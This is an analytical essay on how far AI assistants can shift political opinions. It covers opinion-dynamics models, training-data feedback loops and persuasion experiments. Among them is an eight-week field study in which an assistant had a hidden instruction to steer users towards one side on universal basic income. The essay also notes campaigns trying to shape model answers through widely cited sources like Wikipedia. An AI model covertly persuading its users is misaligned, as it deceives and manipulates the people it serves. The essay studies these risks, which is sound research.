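Competition between assistants has grown. EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* reports that ChatGPT's share of daily American users fell from 57% to 42% in six months, while Gemini's rose from 13% to 25%. If each person used only one assistant, the chance that two randomly chosen users had the same one would have dropped from roughly 35% to 25%. This competition protects people from being steered only where the assistants lean in different directions, and on several political topics they lean the same way.

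Once the speakers react to each other, the problem becomes a game. Hegselmann and colleagues suggest looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no speaker can gain by deviating alone. An equilibrium would predict what happens among skilled rivals, but a ceiling on one assistant's influence must also hold when the rivals are clumsy or happen to help. Under bounded confidence, a rival can help unintentionally, as the bolder liar did in the simulation by Glendinning and colleagues. To find a safe ceiling, the solver would therefore have to choose the other speakers' messages too, so that they help the assistant as much as possible.

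Rivals can also act through an assistant instead of competing with it. NOTUS, an American news site, reports a growing effort by political campaigns to shape the answers language models give voters, though one Republican operative compared it to a space race in which nobody has launched a rocket yet. Assistants are open to this because they draw on outside text. States United examined nearly 1,000 AI answers about elections and found that Wikipedia supplied more than 12% of the links cited in 2026 and was the main source on candidates. Someone who changes a widely cited page may reach the users of several assistants at once, and those assistants' answers would then lean the same way without their makers intending it.

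### Models trained on text that earlier models shaped

An assistant's opinions can also feed back into the next model, because people publish text that the assistant wrote, edited or inspired, and developers train that model partly on such text.

A simple calculation shows when this matters. Suppose that training and instructions always add the same lean, δ, to whatever opinion the training text expresses on average. The first model learns from text that people wrote without AI, so it leans by δ. Then let f be the share of new text that expresses the model's opinion instead of the writer's, and suppose each later model learns only from text written since the last one came out. The second model leans by δ + fδ, the third by δ + fδ + f²δ, and over many versions the lean approaches

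δ/(1 − f).

If f is 0.1, the loop adds 11% to the original lean. If f is 0.5, the lean doubles, and if f is 0.9, it grows tenfold. Developers reduce f when they keep older text in the training data.

The lean grows further if people's own opinions move. If they shift a third of the way towards the model's opinion, as in the earlier table when 49% use it, and f is 0.5, the final lean is three times δ instead of twice. The lean still levels off as long as people's anchors stay fixed. If each generation of users instead treats its shifted opinions as its original ones, opinion drifts by a roughly constant amount with every new version until it nears the end of the scale.

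There is evidence for separate links in this loop. In editing experiments, Tsirtsis and colleagues showed that language models shift the stance of the posts they improve. Other AI systems cite Grokipedia, which creates a faster loop because an assistant that searches the web can pick up another model's text without new training.

Evidence for the whole loop would have to show that a model leans further because of what an earlier model wrote. This is hard to show because a company can change δ between versions. For example, Grok's answers on abortion to strongly liberal users changed so much between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 that the change would have hidden any slow feedback. Developers also rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have little basis for estimating f.

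## Do people have a confidence radius?

Every bounded-confidence result so far has used a value of ε that somebody chose (0.15 for the eleven voters and 0.2 for the six people who split in two). The argument's first premise requires real people to have such a radius, and experiments can test whether they do.

### What each rule predicts for a single message

Suppose a person with opinion x receives the message m and hears nobody else. Under bounded confidence, their opinion shifts by

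w(m − x) if m is within ε of x, and by 0 otherwise.

A more distant message therefore moves people more, until the distance reaches ε and the influence drops to zero. *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks* (Luan, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) connects this rule to an idea from psychology. In 1961 Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland proposed that people have a "latitude of acceptance" around their own attitude and reject messages outside it.

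There are three main alternatives to a confidence radius. Under DeGroot's rule, the shift in a person's view keeps growing in proportion to their distance from the message. Influence might also decline gradually with distance, so that the shift rises, peaks and falls without an abrupt cutoff. Or people might move away from views that are too far from their own, which is often called a backfire effect. The table compares these three rules with the confidence radius, using a weight of about 0.3 for nearby messages. The gradual rule reduces the weight linearly to zero at a distance of 1. In the backfire rule, the weight reaches zero at 0.5 and is negative beyond that.

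| Rule | Message 0.1 away | Message 0.4 away | Message 0.8 away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional influence | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Bounded confidence, ε = 0.15 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradual decline | 0.027 | 0.072 | 0.048 |
| Backfire | 0.024 | 0.024 | −0.144 |

The rules barely differ at a distance of 0.1, so an experiment can only tell them apart if it includes distant messages.

### Estimating colours and counting objects

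Vande Kerckhove, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *Modelling influence and opinion evolution in online collective behaviour*, recruited 861 people online. Participants estimated either the percentage of one colour in a picture or the number of objects in it. They then saw five other answers and could revise their own, twice per picture.

In the model, people move a fixed share of the way to the group's average. The median share was 0.32 for colours and 0.34 for objects at the first revision, and 0.20 and 0.18 at the second. A statistical test did not favour a curve over this linear relationship between distance and movement. In a separate experiment, participants unknowingly faced the same situation twice and often responded differently. This inconsistency accounted for more than two thirds of the model's prediction error, which leaves little for a confidence radius to explain.

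But the experiment hardly tests a radius. In the colour task, half of the first answers were within 5.5 percentage points of the group's average, so a radius of 15 points would rarely have mattered. The tasks also had correct answers, and the researchers deliberately left out political and religious questions. *The law of proportionate growth and its siblings* (2019) reports a similar straight line from other experiments, also on questions with correct answers, in which adjustments were proportional to the distance from the mean estimate.

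### Opinions without a correct answer

*Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (Takács, Flache and Mäs, 2016) reports a more direct test, run at the University of Groningen. In the first study, 89 students rated their opinions on 31 issues from 0 to 100. They then saw one other person's opinion on one issue at a time and rated that issue again, which produced 617 observations.

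Shifts grew roughly in proportion to distance. The fitted equation gives an average shift of about 8 points towards someone 40 points away and about 17 points towards someone 80 points away. If people had a confidence radius of 15 points, both shifts would be zero.

The second study had 100 students and 850 exchanges. About half the time, people did not change their opinion, so Takács and colleagues checked whether bounded confidence could be the reason. If it were, the share of people who did not change should rise with the distance between opinions.

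| Distance from the other person's opinion | Share who did not change their opinion |
|---|---|
| Closest quarter of exchanges | 75.2% |
| Second quarter | 50.5% |
| Most distant half | 50.8% |

The share was highest at the smallest distances and then levelled off. This also counts against a version in which each person has a different radius, because more people would then stop responding as the distance grew.

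Some of the apparent influence may be regression to the mean. If someone's first rating is unusually high by chance, other people's opinions will tend to lie below it, and the second rating will tend to be lower even without any influence. The setting was also unusually free of hostility, because participants saw a number from an anonymous person, whom they probably took for a fellow student, with no sign of that person's political side.

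Other experiments give less clear results. According to *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, early psychological studies found that opinions shift in proportion to the difference between them, but later studies found that this holds only for small differences, and that the shift peaks at some distance and then declines. *Opinion dynamics: Statistical physics and beyond* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes one experiment in which people converged more with peers they perceived as close, which supports bounded confidence. In another, whether someone compromised or adopted the other person's view depended on the difference in their confidence rather than the difference in their opinions.

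*Person-to-person opinion dynamics* (2022) found that when two people's opinions were close in an online game, a model of gradual adjustment predicted their shifts reasonably well. When their opinions were far apart, their behaviour looked more like a choice between separate options. If some people switch sides and others don't move, the average can resemble a smooth, proportional shift, so a good fit to averages doesn't establish how any one person responds.

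Together, these experiments leave open whether influence weakens when opinions are far apart. None shows the sudden drop to zero that the Hegselmann-Krause model assumes.

### Do distant views push people away?

A backfire effect would matter for an upper bound because the controller could then raise people's opinions by stating one far below theirs. The reach limit in the Friedkin-Johnsen model would also need a new proof, since the existing one assumes that people only average what they hear.

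Takács and colleagues tried to provoke such an effect in their second study. In one condition, participants could learn that their partner had betrayed them in a game, sent them an insulting message or studied a different subject. Opinions moved away from the partner's in 8.7% of these exchanges and in 7.4% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the manipulation lowered the partner's average likeability rating only from 60 to 57 out of 100, which is still positive. The result is therefore little evidence about people who truly dislike each other.

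Starnini and colleagues conclude that experiments have not found a reliable backfire effect from distance or dislike, although they mention a study in which a message urging people to change their behaviour had the opposite effect. Luan and colleagues cite a 2018 field experiment in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

Opinions can also move apart without repulsion. *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments* (2022) calls the importance of such negative influence disputed, but describes biased processing of information as a robust finding. People who judge arguments for their own side more favourably can become more extreme after reading a balanced set. Like-minded people can also make each other more extreme by exchanging new arguments for the view they share. A model that reduces each message to a single number can't represent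 either process.

### Evidence from social networks

Social networks provide far more data than laboratory experiments, but researchers have less control over who hears what. *Opinion Dynamics of Online Social Network Users* (Kozitsin, 2020) studied 1.66 million users of VKontakte, Russia's most popular social network. Software used the accounts each user followed in February, July and December 2018 to estimate their attitude towards President Putin at those times, on a scale from 0 (strongly opposed) to 1 (strongly supportive). Kozitsin compared changes of more than 0.05 with the average opinion of the user's friends.

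About 60% of the changes in the first period and 58% in the second were towards the friends' average. The further away the friends were, the more likely users were to move towards them, and the larger these moves tended to be. In some groups the pattern reversed near the ends of the scale. Moves away from friends also became more common with distance, and moves towards friends were most dominant at intermediate distances.

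This fits a gradual decline better than a cut-off, but it doesn't establish influence. Users may have followed new accounts for reasons unrelated to their friends, especially since a presidential election fell between the first two measurements. Kozitsin also shows that the results can be explained without assuming either attraction or repulsion.

For each Reddit or Twitter user they studied, Luan and colleagues measured the span between the lowest and highest opinion among the people that user replied to or followed. Half of that span looks like an estimate of ε.

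| Data | Median span | Half of the span |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, US politics, 24 separate months | 0.29 to 0.36 | 0.15 to 0.18 |
| Twitter, vaccination in Italy | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Twitter, second US presidential debate of 2020 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Twitter, gun control | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Twitter, abortion | 0.56 | 0.28 |

The benchmark's value of 0.15 falls within this range, but that doesn't confirm it. Half the span equals the radius only for a user whose opinion is in the middle of the span, and in the Italian data fewer than half of the users were inside their span. A span would also exist without a cut-off, because any finite set of contacts has a highest and a lowest opinion. The data do show that the spans are narrower than they would be if people chose contacts at random.

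Contact also differs from influence. People reply to posts they want to attack, and a user who never encounters a distant opinion might have been open to it. Luan and colleagues therefore make no claim about how opinions change, and they report that an earlier attempt to fit the bounded-confidence update rule to the Reddit data found only limited support for it. Three of them also co-wrote a 2024 survey of bounded-confidence models, so this caution comes from specialists.

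### Why ε is still unknown

The main obstacle is establishing that people have a confidence radius, rather than the statistical technique for estimating it. *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model* (2025) estimated the radius, ε, from simulated populations whose true radius was known. Even with only ten people, the error was around 0.001, provided the researcher already knew how far people move when they do influence each other. But this kind of method assumes that a radius exists, so it could produce an estimate even for people who don't have one.

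Observing opinions, messages and reactions in real people is harder. Flache, Mäs and colleagues (2017), in *Models of Social Influence*, complain that theoretical studies have multiplied while empirical work remains scarce. *Person-to-person opinion dynamics* adds that the confidence radius, ε, is difficult to interpret and to control in an experiment. A researcher can choose how far a message is from someone's opinion, but can't assign that person a radius.

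This gap matters because small changes in assumptions about individuals can produce very different outcomes for a group, as *Polarization on Social Media* points out. Estrada and colleagues give an example in which a sharp cut-off in influence leaves separate camps, while influence that stays above zero however far apart people's opinions are leads to consensus.

### Does the same radius apply to an AI?

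A confidence radius measured between people might not apply to an assistant. People may dismiss a machine's views more readily than a friend's, or they may accept views from it that they would reject from a political opponent.

The most relevant evidence comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. In the treatment group, GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of written conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

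The AI argued against what these participants believed. On a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), most of them started more than 0.5 from its position. A bounded-confidence model with a radius of 0.15 predicts no change in their beliefs. If influence is instead proportional to distance, and the AI's position is taken as 0, a 20% fall in belief corresponds to an influence weight of 0.2 for the whole conversation.

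A defender of bounded confidence could reply that the AI responded to each person's own reasons instead of sending a single message far from their view. Someone might accept a correction about one piece of evidence while still rejecting the conclusion, and several small steps like this could add up to a large move, much as a controller leads people by staying just inside their radius. *Just the facts*, a follow-up by the same three researchers, fits this reading, because the effect largely disappeared when they told the model to persuade without factual evidence. But if an assistant can fit all those steps into one conversation, the radius offers little protection in practice.

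Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters that the speaker is an AI. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human*, they told some of the 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human expert. Conspiracy beliefs fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them, so the "AI" label didn't prevent persuasion on these topics.

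Conspiracy theories make factual claims that evidence can contradict. The results therefore don't show that people are equally open to distant views on abortion or taxes, where values matter more and measured shifts are generally smaller.

### How the bound changes without a sharp cut-off

For a population that already agrees, the speed limit is the largest shift that any single message can cause, whether or not people have a confidence radius. That shift is wε if influence cuts off at a radius, or the peak of the curve relating shift to distance if influence declines gradually. An experiment that sends messages at many distances from the recipients' views could measure the largest shift without settling which rule is correct.

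The choice of rule still affects how many stages the controller needs. Suppose everyone is at 0.5, the target is 0.8 and w is 0.3 for nearby messages. The controller needs seven stages with a radius of 0.15, five with the gradual decline in the first table and three with proportional influence. If people don't have a radius, a ceiling calculated with one would therefore be too low.

In a divided population, even slight openness to distant views can remove the protection that a confidence radius seems to give. With a strict radius of 0.15, a person who starts 0.5 away from a fixed message and hears nobody else never moves. If distant messages instead have a weight of 0.005, a twentieth of the 0.1 given to nearby messages, the person comes within 0.15 of the message after 241 stages and within 0.05 after 252.

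A gradual decline also gives the controller fewer chances to set off large changes with small pushes, although a very steep decline could still behave much like a cut-off. In the earlier example of 100 and 900 people, a single message made such a difference only because the two groups were just out of each other's range. With a gradual decline, they would already have been influencing each other and would have merged without the message.

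The experiments also suggest a limit that neither rule includes, because influence weakened with repetition. Vande Kerckhove and colleagues found a smaller weight at the second revision, and Takács and colleagues found much smaller shifts after a second message. If the median weights in the picture tasks kept shrinking by the same factor, people would never cover the last 40% or so of the distance to a fixed message. This reach limit would hold only if new arguments, new topics or a few weeks' pause didn't restore the message's influence, and an experiment with two revisions can't show that.

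### Opinions on more than one question

The standard model places everyone on a single line, but people hold views on many linked questions. *Equivalent bounded confidence processes* (2025) notes that extending the model requires choosing how to measure distance between sets of opinions. Estrada and colleagues describe a simple extension in which each opinion evolves independently. *An agent-based model of multi-dimensional opinion dynamics and opinion alignment* (2020) instead combines the differences into one straight-line distance and divides it by the largest distance possible.

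Whether a user listens to an assistant can depend on whether the confidence radius applies to each question separately or to all questions combined. Suppose the two agree on eleven questions and differ by 0.5 on a twelfth, and the radius is 0.15. If the radius applies to each question separately, the user ignores the assistant on the twelfth. If it applies to the root-mean-square difference across all twelve, the distance is 0.5/√12, or about 0.144, and the user listens. An assistant that agrees with people about most things could then influence them on a question where someone with the same opinion on that question, but less agreement elsewhere, could not. A ceiling on influence calculated for that question alone would not account for this.

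### A model built to explain disagreement

Defenders of the model can say that these tests are too demanding. The model was meant to answer Abelson's question about lasting disagreement, and it shows that one simple assumption is enough to produce it, whatever the exact value of ε. Flache and colleagues describe the field's central problem similarly, as explaining how diversity survives even though influence usually makes people more alike.

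On that view, the radius may represent how seldom people encounter distant opinions, rather than how they react to them. The Reddit and Twitter data support the idea that such encounters are rare. This is a reasonable defence of the model as an account of how societies divide. It is less useful for an assistant, because a person who asks a question will see the answer, and what matters then is how they respond to it.

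Bounded-confidence models can reproduce lasting division even if bounded confidence isn't its cause. Stubbornness and fading influence can also keep people divided, and unlike bounded confidence, both would limit how far a patient speaker could lead them.

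## How much AI conversations change opinions, and for how long

To calculate how far a patient speaker could shift people's opinions, we need to know how much one conversation changes a person's opinion and how much of that change lasts. Researchers have measured both in randomised experiments, most of which use an AI that openly argues for a position.

### A single persuasive conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100 before and after. A conversation of about nine minutes moved them 9.4 points on average towards the model's side, compared with a control group that no model tried to persuade. Those who initially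 disagreed moved 15.2 points. In a separate comparison, conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people skilled at persuasion. Participants typed messages to a partner, usually for about 14 minutes, without knowing whether it was a person or an AI. The AI systems shifted participants' opinions by about 13 points on average.

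| Human persuaders | Average shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but this did not measurably improve their results. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to the message length and writing speed of a human debater. Its advantage therefore seems to come from how quickly it can deliver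 information.

The AI also raised more money than human canvassers. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking with a canvasser increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking with the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

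Effects were much smaller in the 2024 US presidential election. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments by David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues in which chatbots argued for a candidate. Among more than 2,300 Americans, a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) also reports a double-digit effect in a test on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (*Artificial intelligence*, Nature Asia, 2025).

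The influence weight of an AI conversation therefore varies with the model and with how familiar the topic is. It may be several times larger for an unfamiliar ballot proposal than for a candidate voters have heard about for years. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive.

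In the British experiments and the American election experiments, AI moved people most when they started on the other side. Some of that difference arises because people who already agree have less room to move. But if people ignored everything beyond a short confidence radius, opponents should have moved least.

### Influence through writing suggestions

An assistant can also affect people's opinions while helping them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and shifted their answers in a survey afterwards.

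A study published in March 2026 looked at AI auto-complete on questions such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. One of the researchers told Science News that few people realise AI is pushing them to think a certain way (*AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that writers did not notice the AI's influence and felt in full control because they could in principle always edit the text.

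In the model of Tsirtsis and colleagues, an AI edit changes only what readers perceive. If the edit also changes the writer's opinion, the AI has a second way to influence opinion, which their simulation leaves out. But Jakesch and colleagues assigned the topic and measured opinions after a single writing task, so their experiment doesn't show how often people write about contested questions with an assistant or how long the effect on the writer lasts.

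### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes and it covertly favors one side. The researchers built a chatbot platform similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used the platform for at least part of a four-week introductory period, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

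| Group | People | Assistant during the eight weeks | Chat in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | 1,422 | Argued against their view when an opening arose | Unrelated topic |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | Unrelated topic |
| Open persuasion | 632 | Unmodified | Argued against their view |

The topic was universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. Velez and colleagues chose it because many Americans have no firm view on it and it fits into conversations about jobs, money and automation. The assistant had a hidden instruction to raise it briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted naturally. Participants received $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

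The assistant had fewer opportunities to bring up basic income than the researchers had expected. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen it mention the subject. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics for all three groups, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Even so, basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

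| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on the five-point survey scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| The same shift on a 0–100 scale | about 1 | about 12 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The last row shows how many more people took the AI's side when the survey question is treated as a hypothetical ballot measure. The 95% confidence intervals run from −1.6 to 3.7 points for covert persuasion and from 16.9 to 24.9 for the open conversation, so the ratio of 21 to 1 is very uncertain. On the survey scale, the ratio is about 10 to 1. The open conversation shifted opinions by 12 points on a 0–100 scale, close to the 13 that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in 2026.

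The comparison also favours the open conversation because participants answered the questions right after it, while many of the covert mentions were days or weeks old. If 40% of an effect remains after a month, 12 points would fall to about 5, still well above 1. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later, but dropped it because the covert effect was so small.

### Why the covert effect was so small

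Persuasion requires people to receive a message and then accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction to compare chatbots with ordinary campaigning. People assigned to the covert group were 51 percentage points more likely to receive at least one argument for the assigned side. If the arguments worked equally well on everyone, reaching the whole group would only roughly double the effect, and most of the gap between the covert and open conversations would remain.

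Among people the arguments reached, Velez and colleagues estimate a shift of 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Brief mentions may persuade less. Sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for the topic within 24 hours of that survey, the estimated effect of being in the covert group was 0.099. But what people chose to discuss determined who was in this subgroup, so the higher figure is only weak evidence of fading.

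More exposure to persuasive conversations did not visibly increase opinion change. The researchers used conversations from before the experiment to predict which participants would offer the most openings for persuasion. The top third then had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third had 0.78, but their opinions moved by similar amounts. Weekly surveys also showed no clear increase in opinion change over time.

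Participants in the covert group agreed slightly more than the control group that the platform felt biased or was trying to persuade them, by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they sent about as many messages. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) report in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* that people find a model less convincing if they think it is politically biased. In Glendinning and colleagues' model, the liar incurs a penalty for lying. Losing users and influence could act as a similar penalty for a company.

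### What the result means for a quiet slant

The experiment is good evidence that a company would have trouble changing minds through occasional asides about one policy, especially since the topic was relatively favourable to persuasion. Questions about economic problems made up 1.8% of conversations on the platform and questions about abortion only 0.04%, so an assistant told to bring up abortion would have had far fewer natural openings.

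A slant can also appear in the answer to a direct question, as it did when Timoneda measured the assistants' positions on abortion. Velez and colleagues came closer to this case in an earlier test on the same platform. They paid 4,423 participants to discuss social media's effect on mental health with a randomly assigned assistant that either covertly argued the effect was positive or gave a balanced account. The covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect in the basic-income experiment. Covert persuasion can work fairly well when the user is already discussing the topic.

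Several other possibilities remain untested:

- **More topics.** An assistant could lean the same way on many related questions, which might affect a person's general outlook. Velez and colleagues note that this would also make the bias easier for auditors to find.
- **Longer use.** Eight weeks is short compared with the years for which someone might use an assistant, and participants had only begun using this one that summer.
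- **Whole populations.** The participants' friends mostly used other assistants, so the experiment couldn't measure what happens when people who talk to one another all receive the same slant.
- **A determined company.** The researchers gave restrained instructions and did not train the models to persuade.

Some features of the experiment, including payments for regular use and the added economic topics, probably made persuasion easier than usual. The covert assistant argued against each person's view, so it pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions. A company with a political goal would push everyone the same way, so a 1-point shift would not cancel out across users. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that an effect this small could matter in a close election.

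### How quickly effects fade

Most of the immediate effect of a conversation disappears within months.

| Experiment | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Social-media test on the Velez platform | Three weeks | 58% |
| Social-media test on the Velez platform | Nine weeks | 16%, too small to distinguish from zero |
| US election experiment | One month | About a third |
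| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), AI systems | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), human persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 5%, too small to distinguish from zero |

In the longest follow-up, 2,782 people rated their opinions again, mostly about ten months later. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. The conspiracy-belief experiments found unusually durable changes, which lasted at least two months.

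The monthly and ten-month results do not fit a constant rate of fading. If 39% of an effect survived each month, less than 0.01% would survive ten months, and an effect of 12.9 points would shrink to about 0.001 points. The measured 1.9 points suggest that fading slows down, or that a small part of the effect is permanent. The studies used different models and issues, so this comparison is rough, but even the lower end of the confidence interval is hundreds of times higher than a constant rate would give.

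### Adding up repeated exposures

Suppose each exposure to an assistant's view shifts a person's opinion by s, and a fraction r of any accumulated shift remains when the next exposure comes. The shift is s after the first exposure, s + rs after the second and s + rs + r²s after the third. After n exposures it is

s(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r).

If r is below 1, the total cannot exceed s/(1 − r), however many exposures follow. If nothing fades (r = 1), the total after n exposures is ns. The table uses s = 0.5 points.

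| Fraction retained between exposures (r) | Shift after 8 exposures | Largest possible shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 4.0 | No limit |

These numbers are illustrative, not fitted to the eight-week study. If half the shift is retained, eight exposures give a total of about 1 point, close to the study's result. Two exposures of 0.5 points each with no fading would give the same total. People in the covert group averaged only about 1.2 conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side. A single final measurement can't distinguish a weak message from one that people rarely heard or soon forgot.

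More frequent exposures can produce a larger total shift because less of each shift fades before the next exposure, which makes r higher. If half of a shift fades each week, weekly exposures of 0.5 points can never add up to more than 1 point. With daily exposures of the same size, about 91% of the shift remains from one exposure to the next, and the maximum rises to 5.3 points.

A small permanent part would matter even more over long periods. Suppose 14% of each 0.5-point shift never fades and the rest halves between exposures. The total shift is then 1.4 points after eight exposures and 7.9 after a hundred, and it keeps growing until it reaches the end of the scale. This assumes the hundredth exposure works as well as the first, but people in the picture-estimation and Groningen experiments responded less to repeated messages. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) call for research on whether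 repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

### From an effect to a model parameter

The same sum appears in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. Leave other people aside for the moment, and let d be how far someone has moved from their original opinion, x₀. If an assistant states ν at every stage with influence weight w, then

d(t+1) = (1 − λ − w)·d(t) + w(ν − x₀).

The formula for repeated exposures therefore applies with s = w(ν − x₀) and r = 1 − λ − w. At a stage without a message, the person keeps a share 1 − λ of the shift, so an experiment could estimate w from the immediate effect and λ, the person's stubbornness, from a follow-up survey. In practice, both estimates require information that the experiments don't supply.

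To calculate w, we need to know how far the message was from the person's opinion. The 12.9-point effect corresponds to a weight of 0.26 if people started at 50 on average and the AI's position counts as 100. If its arguments expressed a position of only 75, the weight is 0.52. Participants may also misread the message. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, showed 304 people short AI answers and found that a surprisingly large number of participants' responses moved away from the AI's stance, often because the person had misunderstood that stance.

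Stubbornness depends on how much real time one stage represents. The table assumes that 39% of a shift remains after a month and that the shift fades steadily. The last column adds one conversation per stage, with a weight of 0.26.

| Length of a stage | Stubbornness λ | Highest opinion that someone who starts at 0 can reach | Long-run shift, as a share of the distance to ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month | 0.61 | 0.39 | 30% |
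| A week | 0.19 | 0.81 | 57% |
| A day | 0.03 | 0.97 | 89% |

The third column gives the reach limit that holds for every strategy, and this limit nearly disappears when stages are short. Its proof assumes that the controller speaks only once per stage. Someone who consults an assistant every day has less time between messages to return to their original opinion. The daily figure in the last column is unrealistic, because few people would have a 14-minute political argument every day with the same effect each time. But the calculation shows that deriving a reach limit from a measured rate of fading also requires a limit on how often people hear the message.

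If we instead use the slower average rate of fading over ten months, about 18% a month, the long-run shift from monthly conversations rises from 30% to 59%. The conversations themselves may also change how stubborn people are. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that AI conversations reduced people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days. If less confident people hold their original opinions less firmly, an estimate of λ from before people started using an assistant could be too high.

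### Forgetting, or the influence of friends?

A follow-up survey one month later also can't show why a participant's opinion returned to where it started. The person may be attached to the original opinion, or friends who took no part in the experiment may have pulled them back to it. This limitation matters more for a whole population.

Stubbornness and the influence of friends have different consequences once everyone uses the assistant, because friends' opinions then move too. Suppose a person loses 61% of a shift each month, with half of that loss due to stubbornness and half to friends. Monthly conversations with a weight of 0.26 would move a single participant 30% of the way to ν. If everyone had those conversations, λ would be 0.305 and the population would move 46% of the way. If friends caused all of the fading, λ would be zero and the population would eventually move all the way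 to ν.

An experiment could separate the two causes by giving the same assistant to whole groups of friends or communities and comparing them with individuals who use it alone. The experiments described here randomised individuals, so they can't establish whether a population has a reach limit.

### Do experiments give a better limit than models?

Experiments are probably more realistic than the models, which leave out users who never raise the subject, skip over an aside or become suspicious. In the benchmark model, a controller can win all eleven voters in ten stages, but in the eight-week field experiment a covert assistant moved people by about 1 point. That experiment is a better starting point than any of the calculated optima for forecasting what a slightly biased assistant will do next year.

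But a measured effect is a poor upper limit, because it applies only to the systems and strategies that the researchers tried. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8, so a ceiling based on the first version would have been too low within eight months. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination they tested would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. Measured effects are therefore lower limits on what a better strategy could achieve, like the nine votes that the genetic algorithm found in the benchmark when eleven were possible.

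Experiments could come closer to measuring an upper limit if there is a limit to how far people can be persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories that propose such a psychological limit. If these theories are right, effects should level off as AI systems improve. The AI systems in the 2026 study averaged about 13 points, compared with an estimated 15.9 for the best combination a year earlier. This isn't evidence of levelling off, because the two studies used different issues and control conditions.

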